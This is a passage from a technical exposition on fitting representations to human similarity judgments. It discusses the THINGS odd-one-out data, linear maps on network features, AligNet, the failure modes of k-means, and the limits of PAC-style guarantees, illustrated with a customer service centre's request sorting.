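Experiments offer another way to test the bounds. Psychologists and computer scientists have collected similarity judgments from thousands of people and fitted maps and networks to those judgments. Most of the studies below use odd-one-out questions, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. None of these studies follows the service centre's protocol exactly, but they measure how well a fitted representation predicts judgments the learner has not seen.

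### The THINGS judgments and their ceiling

THINGS is a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people random sets of three pictures from it and asked them to pick the odd one out. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used an early release of 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used a later release of 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, or about 380 per person.

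People often disagree about these questions. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues therefore collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 random triplets. From these they estimated that even the best possible predictor would match only about 67 per cent of individual answers, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

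Because of this ceiling, no representation fits the judgments perfectly, so we should expect the number of judgments needed to grow like 1/ε², not 1/ε. The best representation in a class can't score above the 67 per cent ceiling, so a fitted one that scores 60 per cent has an excess error of at most 7 percentage points, even if we don't know which representation is best.

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the 4.7 million answers in the later release cover at most 0.44 per cent of them. In theory this share doesn't matter, because the number of triplets needed to position known items grows with nd, the number of items times the number of dimensions. A program called VICE gives each object its own position in 45 dimensions, without using the pictures. That makes nd about 83,000, so the release has about 56 answers for each coordinate.

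VICE matches about 64 per cent of people's answers, according to Muttenthaler and colleagues. The test used new triplets of objects that were already in the training data, since VICE can't position an object it wasn't trained on. Its excess error is at most about 3 percentage points. Even without its constants, the formula nd/ε² gives an upper bound of 24 points for the 1.46 million answers in the early release and 13 points for 4.7 million.

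### Linear maps on frozen features

In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues wanted to know how well existing image networks predict the same answers for objects that the learner has never seen judged. They left each network unchanged and fitted a square matrix W to its features. The similarity s between two pictures is the dot product of their feature lists after applying W. For pictures 1, 2 and 3, the model's probability that a person pairs 1 with 2, and so removes 3, is

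exp(s₁₂) / (exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃)).

They chose W to make the observed answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of its squared entries.

To test the maps on new objects, they put two thirds of the objects in a training set and the rest in a test set. A triplet is usable only if all three of its objects are in the same set, so the split discarded two thirds of the answers, leaving about 433,000 triplets for training and 54,000 for testing.

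The best networks reached 60 to 61.5 per cent on the new objects, so the excess error of the fitted maps was at most 6 to 7 percentage points. For a map from 768 features to 768 outputs, the earlier formula for triplets, d1d2/ε², would require about 180 million judgments to guarantee an excess error of 5.7 points. That is over 400 times as many as the researchers used, and the formula covers only new triplets of known items, which is an easier problem.

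The number of entries in W can't explain this success. The training set had about 1,236 objects, while ResNet-50, one of the networks in the study, describes each picture with 2,048 features. If no object's feature list is a linear combination of the others', a linear map can place the training objects in any positions, just as VICE can. Where it places a new object depends on the penalty and on whether the network already gives similar objects similar features. Bounds for maps of limited norm, such as Shen's, fit this situation better than bounds that count entries.

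The fitted maps also worked on other pictures and a different task. Two smaller studies, with 118 and 144 pictures, each had 20 people arrange the pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The maps were fitted without any of these judgments, but they substantially improved the agreement between the networks' similarities and people's arrangements.

Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. The training data and objective mattered much more, and the best results came from networks trained on captioned pictures or on very large, varied collections. This fits the theory, in which a frozen network's weights add nothing to the number of judgments needed, but the quality of its features limits what any map can achieve. Networks trained on collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned pictures had similar accuracy, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more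 pictures would close the remaining gap.

### What random triplets leave undetermined

A map that predicts odd-one-out answers well can still damage the features for other purposes. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image networks, and found each one's nearest neighbour under a network's original features. After they applied a map fitted to the THINGS answers in much the same way as in 2022, only 12.2 per cent of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour.

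This is because THINGS has one picture per object, and a random triplet usually contains three very different objects. The answers therefore depend mostly on broad categories, such as animals and tools, and none of them is about which of two photographs of a dog is more like a third. The penalty on the squared entries of W makes this worse by shrinking every direction that doesn't help predict the answers, including those that distinguish one dog from another.

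Muttenthaler and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one changes the penalty so that it pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead of towards zero. A multiple of the identity leaves all relative distances unchanged. With this penalty, 73.7 per cent of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The second, the gLocal transform, also penalises changes in how similar each ImageNet photograph is to the others, with most weight on its close neighbours. That raised the figure to 76.3 per cent, so the simpler change accounts for most of the improvement.

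The original map made the features worse for learning new categories from a few examples and for spotting unusual pictures, while the gLocal transform made them better at both. Yet the gLocal transform was only marginally less accurate than the original map on four sets of human judgments. The researchers again kept the training and test objects separate, so the features didn't get worse because the original map failed to generalise to new objects. A PAC guarantee limits the error on questions drawn in the same way as the training questions, and both maps did well on such questions.

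The same thing could happen to the service centre if the staff sort requests into "billing", "delivery" and "other". Their judgments would not record how requests within a pile differ, so a map fitted only to those piles may be useless for dividing the billing questions later.

### Using a fitted map to label millions of triplets

Collecting enough human judgments to train a whole network in the usual way is too expensive. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) introduces AligNet, a four-step method that fits one map to human judgments and then uses the map to generate many more judgments.

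1. Fit a linear map to the frozen features of a large image network, the teacher. The map has to reproduce VICE's estimate of how likely people are to give each answer, not just single answers.
2. Apply the map to about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and group them with k-means.
3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one group and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
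4. Retrain other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The second step runs k-means under a map learned from human judgments, as Ashtiani and Ben-David's protocol does, but here the groups serve only to select useful triplets, and the researchers chose the number of groups based on how quickly the k-means objective falls as k grows.

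The table gives the percentage of THINGS answers that each of several networks matched. The third column is for a linear map on frozen features. The fourth is for a control in which the student copied the teacher's original features without any human judgments.

| Network | Original | Linear map | Copy of unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
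| DINOv2, trained without labels | 51.2 | 60.5 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 40.6 | 61.0 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained to match pictures with text | 43.2 | 61.5 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| Teacher (a larger SigLIP) | 44.2 | 61.7 | – | – |

For the last three students, retraining the whole network added only 1 to 2 percentage points to what a linear map on frozen features achieved. For ViT-B, the linear map reached only 45.5 per cent, while retraining with AligNet reached 60.5, about the same as the other students. Either ViT-B's original features lacked information that people use, or the penalty kept the linear map too close to the identity. The control shows that about half of ViT-B's improvement came from imitating a better network and the rest depended on human judgments.

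The scores for the original features make the gains look somewhat larger than they are, because they use dot products, which depend on the length of the feature vectors. The 2022 study used the cosine of the angle between the vectors and found that it nearly always does as well or better. It is also safest to treat the results as applying to new triplets, not new objects, because the teacher learned from VICE's probabilities and VICE had fitted positions for all 1,854 objects.

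Ten million labels generated by a teacher model contain no more information about people than the human judgments used to fit the teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that generating more than that didn't improve the student models' performance on other tasks.

In a test on different pictures, 473 people answered new odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs. The students may have seen some of these photographs in training, but never with a human judgment. When the three photographs came from different categories, the students matched the majority answer 66 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 57 per cent before retraining. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. Each person has quirks, and a model that has learned from thousands of people can predict the popular answer more reliably than one of them can, so the students' higher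 score doesn't mean they understand human similarity better than humans do.

When all three photographs came from one category, the students scored 59 to 63 per cent. A linear map alone sometimes lowered scores on these comparisons. The smallest ImageNet network fell from 51 to 43 per cent, even though its map had the penalty that favours the identity.

### Social videos and food photographs

Much smaller data sets can also be useful. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments from 245 participants. The participants compared three-second clips of two people interacting, from a set of 250, and were told to focus on what the people were doing. The training set had 24,096 triplets from 200 of the clips, and the test set had 368 triplets from the other 50. Most of the remaining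 judgments presumably involved clips from both sets.

They adapted several video and image networks with low-rank updates, which changed less than 2 per cent of the weights. The training objective was both to put the two clips that a person had paired closer together than either was to the odd one out, and to make the distances across a whole batch of clips correlate with how often people had paired them.

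The main measure was R², the squared rank correlation between a network's distances and people's judgments over pairs of test clips. The R² of V-JEPA 2.1, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, rose from 0.058 to 0.165. The ceiling was only 0.213, because 368 triplets provide an average of fewer than two answers per pair of clips compared.

V-JEPA 2.1 has about 86 million weights, so the update may have had as many as 1.7 million adjustable parameters, or 70 for every training triplet. With that many, a generalization bound based on parameter count guarantees nothing useful, yet the network improved on clips not used in training.

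Part of this improvement was possible without the 24,096 judgments. In a control experiment, Garcia and Isik replaced them with similarities computed from written captions of the training clips, and R² still reached 0.123. Distances computed from the test clips' captions, without any video, gave an R² of 0.134. The adapted V-JEPA 2.1 matched 70.65 per cent of the odd-one-out answers and the caption distances matched 70.38 per cent, a difference of one triplet out of 368. The advantage of learning from human judgments is clearer in R² than in accuracy, and 50 clips are a small test set for either measure.

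The food experiment by Tatli and colleagues is at the other extreme, with about 190,000 judgments of only 100 photographs. These cover up to 39 per cent of all possible questions of the form "is x more like y or z?" As described earlier, a Gaussian kernel did best in a test that mixed new photographs with familiar ones.

However, the researchers compressed each photograph's features to two numbers before fitting anything. A linear map of two features can only stretch, rotate or flatten a plane, and its matrix WᵀW has just three distinct entries, so no number of judgments can make it capture the similarities among 100 foods precisely. The kernel's advantage shows that a nonlinear map is needed with two features, but a linear map on the original features might have done as well as the kernel.

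### Stating the criterion in words

A user can name the kind of similarity that matters instead of giving examples. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, trained a model that takes two pictures and a phrase such as "pose" or "lighting" and returns how similar the pictures are in that respect. Someone who wants photographs grouped by lighting then doesn't need to provide any judgments.

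The judgments come from people other than the user. The researchers generated 22,157 training sets of three pictures that differ in several ways at once, and asked people to pick the odd one out in each set under about ten criteria. They used the resulting 938,960 votes to adapt an existing network that processes both pictures and text.

The test used 2,000 further sets of generated pictures, which were new but came from the same process as the earlier ones. Two older similarity measures, which can't take a criterion into account, agreed with a randomly chosen vote 46 and 51 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, reached 58.4 per cent when given the criterion, and the adapted model reached 64.7 per cent.

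Wang and colleagues compare these figures with a human consensus of 67.5 per cent, the probability that two votes on the same question agree. But their formula allows the same vote to be drawn twice, which inflates the figure. With an average of 4.7 votes per question, two different people agree only about 59 per cent of the time. By that measure, Gemini agrees with a person about as often as another person does, and the adapted model agrees more often. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score higher than both 59 and 67.5 per cent, so neither is a ceiling like the one for THINGS, and we can't use them to bound the excess error.

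A harder test used the outputs of 17 image-processing programs not used in training. The adapted model scored 10.0 percentage points below the researchers' consensus figure, while the best existing model scored 15.8 points below it. The adapted model also has trouble judging similarity by a single criterion. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated two ducks as more similar to another two ducks than to two objects of a different kind, although the counts were equal.

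A user may also find it hard to put a criterion into words, or may describe one criterion and sort by another. A small sorted sample can help in both cases. If the service centre had a similar model for text, the staff could write down 50 possible criteria in advance and use 300 sorted requests to choose among them, as they could with fixed maps.

### Accuracy against the number of judgments

Each of the human results above comes from a single training set size, so it is a weak test of the bounds. If a fitted map scores 61 per cent and the ceiling is 67, the 6-point gap could be excess error, which more judgments would reduce, or a limit of the features, which more judgments can't change. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of judgments, can separate the two. It would also test whether excess error shrinks like 1/√m, as the bounds suggest.

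Tatli and colleagues provide such curves, but for simulated answers. They trained on 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 triplets, repeated each run 50 times, and tested on new random items. With more training triplets, accuracy on new triplets rose and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. Reaching 70 per cent accuracy took about five times as many triplets when the true map had rank 10 as when it had rank 2. With 5,000 triplets, accuracy fell steadily as the rank increased. The results have the form the theory predicts, but the simulated user judged by a map from the same class of maps that the learner fits, which a person may not do.

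The 2022 and 2024 studies of THINGS allow a rough comparison for human judgments, because the later data release is 3.2 times as large. If the best linear map's whole gap of 5.7 points in 2022 was excess error, and that error shrank like 1/√m, the larger release should have reduced the gap to about 3.2 points and raised the accuracy to about 64 per cent. The teacher in the 2024 study reached 61.7 per cent, hardly better than the 61.5 of 2022. The two studies used different networks and training objectives, so this isn't a proper learning curve, but it suggests that the features, not a shortage of judgments, caused most of the gap.

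Garcia and Isik made a much smaller comparison, giving one of their video networks 6 per cent more triplets in each round of training. R² rose from 0.146 to 0.157, and they conclude that more constraints help. But the share of odd-one-out answers the network matched fell from 70.7 to 66.6 per cent. With 368 test triplets, either change could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also examine how the size of their data set affects the model, but their votes come from many people and cover thousands of criteria. The useful range of data set sizes for one person's grouping is far lower. The smallest human training set behind the results above has 24,096 triplets, about 80 times the 300 judgments that the service centre can collect.

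The THINGS answers are public, so researchers could measure part of the missing curve of accuracy against number of answers without collecting new ones. They could fit the same map to random subsets of 300, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 triplets and test each fit on the same new objects. They should vary the number of training objects separately, because a map fit to a million answers about 50 objects may predict the similarities of a new object less accurately than one fit to 10,000 answers about 1,000 objects.

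## What the guarantee does not cover

If the service centre collected as many judgments as the bounds require, the chosen map would be nearly as good as the best one in its class, but the staff could still be unhappy with the groups. The program may be unable to find the best-fitting map, or even the best map may be poor. The errors may all fall on one small group, or on requests that arrived after the sorting. The staff may also not have a single grouping in mind.

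### Stopping points of k-means

The best-fit learner needs the true k-means minimum under every map in the class. Ashtiani and Ben-David leave computing time to future work. They note that a similar uniqueness condition has made k-means efficient to solve, but the learner would still have to search infinitely many maps.

Practical programs instead repeat the two steps described earlier and stop when every item is nearest to its own group's centre. *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Silva-Sánchez and Lederman, 2025) proves that in noisy data with many features, almost every division into two groups is such a stopping point. A program that starts from one of these divisions returns it unchanged.

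In their model, each feature of the two true centres is a random number with variance 1, and each item equals its centre plus noise of variance σ² in every feature. If 40 items with σ² = 40 start in two groups of 20 that are correct except for one misplaced item, that item's average squared distance per feature is 39.8 to the centre of the wrong group and 42 to the centre of the right one. It is nearer to the wrong centre because it is one of the 20 items averaged to get that centre. Noise alone would make the squared distances 38 and 42, and the real difference between the groups adds only 1.8 to the 38.

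Each additional feature widens the gap by 2.2 on average, while random variation in the gap grows only with the square root of the number of features, so with enough features the item almost certainly stays where it is. A union bound extends this to every item and nearly every starting grouping once the number of features reaches order n³. For 40 items at this noise level, that means hundreds of thousands of features, although Silva-Sánchez and Lederman describe their analysis as conservative.

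Other methods can group the items without much difficulty. In simulations, k-means did much better when the features were compressed to the four combinations along which the items varied most. Without compression, adding features beyond some point made the results worse, even though each new feature carried additional information about the groups.

Hartigan's algorithm (1975) avoids the trap by moving one item at a time, and only when the move lowers the k-means objective. To test a move, it compares the squared distance to the item's own centre, multiplied by c/(c − 1), with the squared distance to the other centre, multiplied by c/(c + 1), where c is the size of each centre's group. In our example, 39.8 becomes 41.9 and 42 becomes 40, so the item moves to the correct group. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026)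 proves that with enough features, the correct grouping is very likely to be this algorithm's only stopping point.

They also compared the two algorithms on 200 newsgroup messages with 5,000 features each, keeping the best of 500 runs. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the true groups) to 1 (perfect agreement), the usual procedure scored 0.27 and Hartigan's algorithm 0.54. Yet the k-means objectives of the two results were 193.72 and 193.46, a difference of about 0.1 per cent. Two quite different groupings therefore had nearly equal objectives, which the uniqueness condition is meant to exclude.

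The service centre is less exposed to this failure if its file is large. With 10,000 requests in ten equal groups, each request contributes only a thousandth of its group's centre. Ordinary bad stopping points are still possible, but the direct count for linear maps remains valid because each item is still in the group with the nearest centre, which keeps the borders flat. If the program always chooses its starting centres by the same rule, without using the judgments, the guarantee holds for the groupings it returns. The guarantee is then relative to the best grouping the program returns under any map, which may be worse than the best true minimum.

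### Fitting answers that contradict each other

Triplets can be fitted without running k-means, but finding the best fit is still hard. Random positions on a line satisfy half of any set of triplets on average. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, show that once a few answers conflict, no efficient program can always find an arrangement that satisfies more than 51 per cent of the triplets, even if one exists that satisfies 99 per cent. This holds however many dimensions the program uses, assuming that P ≠ NP and that the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the difficulty of approximation, is true.

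The proof uses triplets that all share one anchor, so only each item's distance from that anchor matters. The task is then to rank the items to satisfy as many statements of the form "u is nearer than v" as possible. Guruswami and colleagues showed in 2008, under the same assumptions, that no efficient program can reliably do much better at this than a random ranking.

A program might search only for a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that even this is intractable in the worst case, including for a linear map with a single output. It also proves that gradient methods need exponentially many steps to reach a local optimum on some sets of triplets.

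Shen's efficient method for linear maps avoids these hard cases by assuming that some allowed map satisfies every triplet with a margin of 1. The method minimises a penalty that is zero when an answer is right by at least that margin and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The average penalty is never lower than the error rate. Under Shen's assumption, the true map has no penalty, so the minimum is zero and the error on new triplets is small.

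Wrong answers weaken this guarantee quickly. If an answer contradicts the true map, the penalty is 1 plus the difference between the two squared distances. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong and the difference is typically 5, the true map's average penalty is 0.6, so the guarantee allows an error of 60 per cent. In the THINGS data, even the best possible predictor would fail to match about a third of individual answers. Shen's method also can't limit the number of outputs, so the fitted map may have as many outputs as there are features.

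These hardness results all concern the worst case, and real judgments may be much easier to fit. In their paper on margins, Arvanitakis and colleagues cite a survey which found that popular methods usually fit nearly all their training triplets. A failed search also shows up as a poor fit to the sample, though the centre can't tell whether the program missed a better map or the class doesn't contain one.

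### When the best map is poor

If the learner has found the map that best fits a large sample, that map's error can show that the whole class is inadequate. Uniform convergence keeps every map's error on the sample within ε of its error on the file. So if the best-fitting map misplaces 30 per cent of the sample, every map in the class misplaces at least 30 per cent minus ε of the file. More judgments won't help, and the centre needs better features or a richer class.

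A class can be inadequate because its maps have too few outputs. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo prove that, for any D of at least 240, there is a set of triplets that some arrangement in D dimensions satisfies completely but that no arrangement in far fewer dimensions satisfies much better than chance. Accuracy stays below ½ + ε when the number of dimensions is at most a small constant times ε²D.

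The proof uses nD/240 triplets drawn at random from n items, with each answer decided by a coin toss. These answers can contradict one another only if they form a loop, which is unlikely when n is much larger than D². If they don't, some arrangement of the items satisfies them all, and a further argument shows that D dimensions are enough. But arrangements in d dimensions have a capacity of order nd, so they can't fit coin tosses much better than chance once the number of triplets is a large multiple of nd. With nD/240 triplets, this happens when d is a small enough fraction of D.

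Doubling the number of outputs from 256 to 512 may therefore bring no measurable improvement, even if a much larger number would give a perfect fit. Programs that search documents by comparing lists of numbers have a related limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) defines the smallest number of dimensions a model needs to rank the relevant documents first for every query, given a table of which documents are relevant to which queries. A model with fewer dimensions can't do this, however it is trained.

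The collapse theorem is less alarming than it sounds. With nD/240 triplets, Warren's theorem and Hoeffding's inequality rule out an accuracy above 60 per cent only when D reaches about 110,000 times d. The answers are also coin tosses, so even the perfect arrangement in D dimensions would not help predict answers to new triplets.

A simulation in the same paper is closer to a real notion of similarity. The researchers placed 1,000 points at random on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, used the true distances to answer a million triplet comparisons, and fitted positions in fewer dimensions. With about 5 per cent of the true number of dimensions, accuracy was roughly 72 per cent, which is poor but well above chance.

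Having too few dimensions is mainly a problem when the user cares about fine distinctions among many items. For a user who only wants k groups, as we saw earlier, k − 1 outputs are enough for any grouping that k-means can produce under a linear map. Clear differences between items also keep the fit from failing completely. With the 20 per cent margin discussed earlier, some arrangement on a single line satisfies at least 56 per cent of the triplets.

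### Small groups

The error in the guarantee is an average over the whole file. Suppose 2 per cent of the centre's requests report a safety hazard, and k-means puts all of them with the delivery questions. This adds only 0.02 to the share of misplaced requests, or 0.04 to Δ, which counts each one twice. Both figures are within a permitted error of 0.05. Reducing the permitted excess error to 0.01 would take 25 times as many judgments at the 1/ε² rate, and would still allow half the hazard reports to be misplaced.

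K-means also tends to miss small groups. Suppose k = 2, and one group holds 98 per cent of the items, spread in a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The other 2 per cent sit together at a single point. K-means gives them their own centre only if they are more than about 6.7 standard deviations from the middle of the large group. Otherwise, splitting the large group lowers the objective more. A suitable map could stretch the distance between the groups, but choosing that map lowers the expected sample error by only about 2 percentage points if it changes nothing else.

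The sample may also miss a small group entirely. With 200 judgments, this happens about 13 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the file.

Stratified sampling can reduce this risk. The centre divides the file into parts, called strata, using information it already has, such as keywords, the web form a customer used or the output of an existing clustering program, then draws a chosen number of requests from each. Suppose the whole 1 per cent group falls in a stratum that holds 5 per cent of the file. The group makes up a fifth of that stratum, so judging 20 requests there would miss the group only about 1 per cent of the time. If the group is spread evenly across the strata, stratifying barely helps.

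To estimate the error over the whole file, the learner must correct for the uneven sampling. If a quarter of the judgments come from a stratum that holds 5 per cent of the file, each should count one fifth as much as it would in an ordinary random sample. If small groups matter as much as large ones, the learner can instead give every stratum equal weight, or set a separate limit on the error in each.

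Separate limits for each stratum require more judgments. Checking a finished model to within 10 percentage points takes 185 fresh judgments for the whole file. Doing so in each of ten strata, with 95 per cent confidence in all ten results together, takes 300 judgments per stratum, or 3,000 in total. A stratum with only 100 requests needs fewer, because the staff can sort all of them.

### New kinds of request

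The proof assumes that every request in the file was equally likely to be sampled. Requests about a product launched next month could not have been sampled, so the guarantee does not cover them. If new kinds of request make up a fifth of next month's file, and the model misplaces 15 per cent of the rest, the overall error could be as high as 32 per cent.

New requests can also disrupt the old groups. With the map that divides length by four, k-means with k = 2 groups the four requests from the start by mentions of a payment, as the staff want. Suppose two 400-word requests then arrive, one with no mention of a payment and one with four. The sum of squared distances to the centres is 106 if all six requests are grouped by payment, but only 28 if the two long requests are separated from the four old ones. K-means therefore puts all the old requests in one group, although neither they nor the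 map has changed.

The staff can avoid this by keeping the old group centres fixed and assigning each new request to the nearest one. In the example, both long requests join the right groups. This doesn't work for a subject that needs its own group. Requests unusually far from every centre may reveal some of these subjects without any judgments, but only if the map preserves the features that make those requests unusual. To restore a guarantee for the model's current error, the staff have to sort a fresh random sample that includes the new requests.

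### Users without a single grouping

So far we have assumed that the user has one fixed grouping C*, even if no map can reproduce it. One objection is that similarity is too flexible to have a single definition, an argument that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1972. Two requests about the same faulty kettle may be alike to an engineer but different to a lawyer, if only one customer was injured. The same member of staff may group them together one day and separate them the next, depending on the purpose.

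Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether distances can describe similarity at all. In Tversky's contrast model, each item is a set of features, and the similarity of x to y is

a·f(X ∩ Y) − b·f(X − Y) − c·f(Y − X).

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, and a, b and c are positive weights. The first term raises the similarity for features that x and y share, and the other two lower it for features that only one of them has. Suppose x is a complaint about a late parcel, and y is a complaint about a late parcel, a damaged box and a missing refund. If f counts features, a = b = 1 and c = ½, then the similarity of x to y is 0 but the similarity of y to x is −1. A distance is the same in both directions, so no representation can reproduce this difference.

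That asymmetry doesn't matter when the user makes piles, because two requests are either in the same pile or not. Triplets are more vulnerable. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) reports experiments in which people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. Any fixed distance gets at least one of these three answers wrong, so no class can achieve an error below a third on such questions.

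The evidence for some context effects is weaker. Under Tversky's diagnosticity principle, the features people use to group a set of items gain weight in their similarity judgments, so adding one item can change how similar the others seem. Evers and Lakens (2014) found an average effect of 4.75 per cent, in line with Tversky's result, but no significant remaining effect of diagnosticity (0.41 per cent). FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

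People can also be inconsistent when the task stays the same. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. They were consistent about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture, but often changed their minds about borderline ones, such as bookends. The centre can measure this by asking someone to sort the same 100 requests into named piles twice. If 10 requests change piles, any fixed grouping disagrees with at least 10 of the 200 placements, so its average error over the two sorts is at least 5 per cent.

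Robert Nosofsky replied to Tversky in 1986. As Born and colleagues summarise his reply, distances can match human judgments very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions. In our terms, the user has a different linear map for each context. In the earlier example with eight buttons, the user might weight colour for one purpose and size for another. Both weightings are valid, but if a learner mixes judgments made for the two purposes, no single grouping will fit them all.

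Born and colleagues built this idea into a model that uses a context image to adjust its similarities. In one example, the model has to find the odd one out among pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A version without context picks the dog, leaving two vehicles. When the context image shows a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model pick the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals.

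The model starts from the frozen features of an existing image network and fits one linear map for all contexts. Another layer turns the context image's features into a second matrix, which re-weights and mixes the mapped features before the model compares the images. The researchers trained it on about a million trials. The table shows the percentage of test answers matched by two networks already adapted to human similarity judgments with AligNet, described earlier.

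| Network | Frozen features | One map for all contexts | Map that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |

Context added about 9 percentage points in both cases. (The improvement of "up to 15%" that Born and colleagues report is relative to the accuracy of the single map.)

The experiment doesn't show that all of this gain comes from re-weighting, because the participants never chose an odd one out. They saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the query. The researchers then grouped those two with an image the participant hadn't picked, counted that image as the odd one out, and used the query as the context. A model with one fixed notion of similarity could therefore do well by rejecting whichever image is least like the query, but the fixed models in the comparison were not given the query.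 Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the rest, which the original task did not require.

Letting the map depend on context also makes the class much richer. The single map has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, while the layer that produces the context matrix has at least 9.4 million. The service centre has far too few judgments to fit such a layer from scratch. If it knows in advance which purposes matter, it can ask the staff to sort each round with one purpose in mind, then fit a separate map for each purpose. Three purposes with 300 requests each would take 900 placements.
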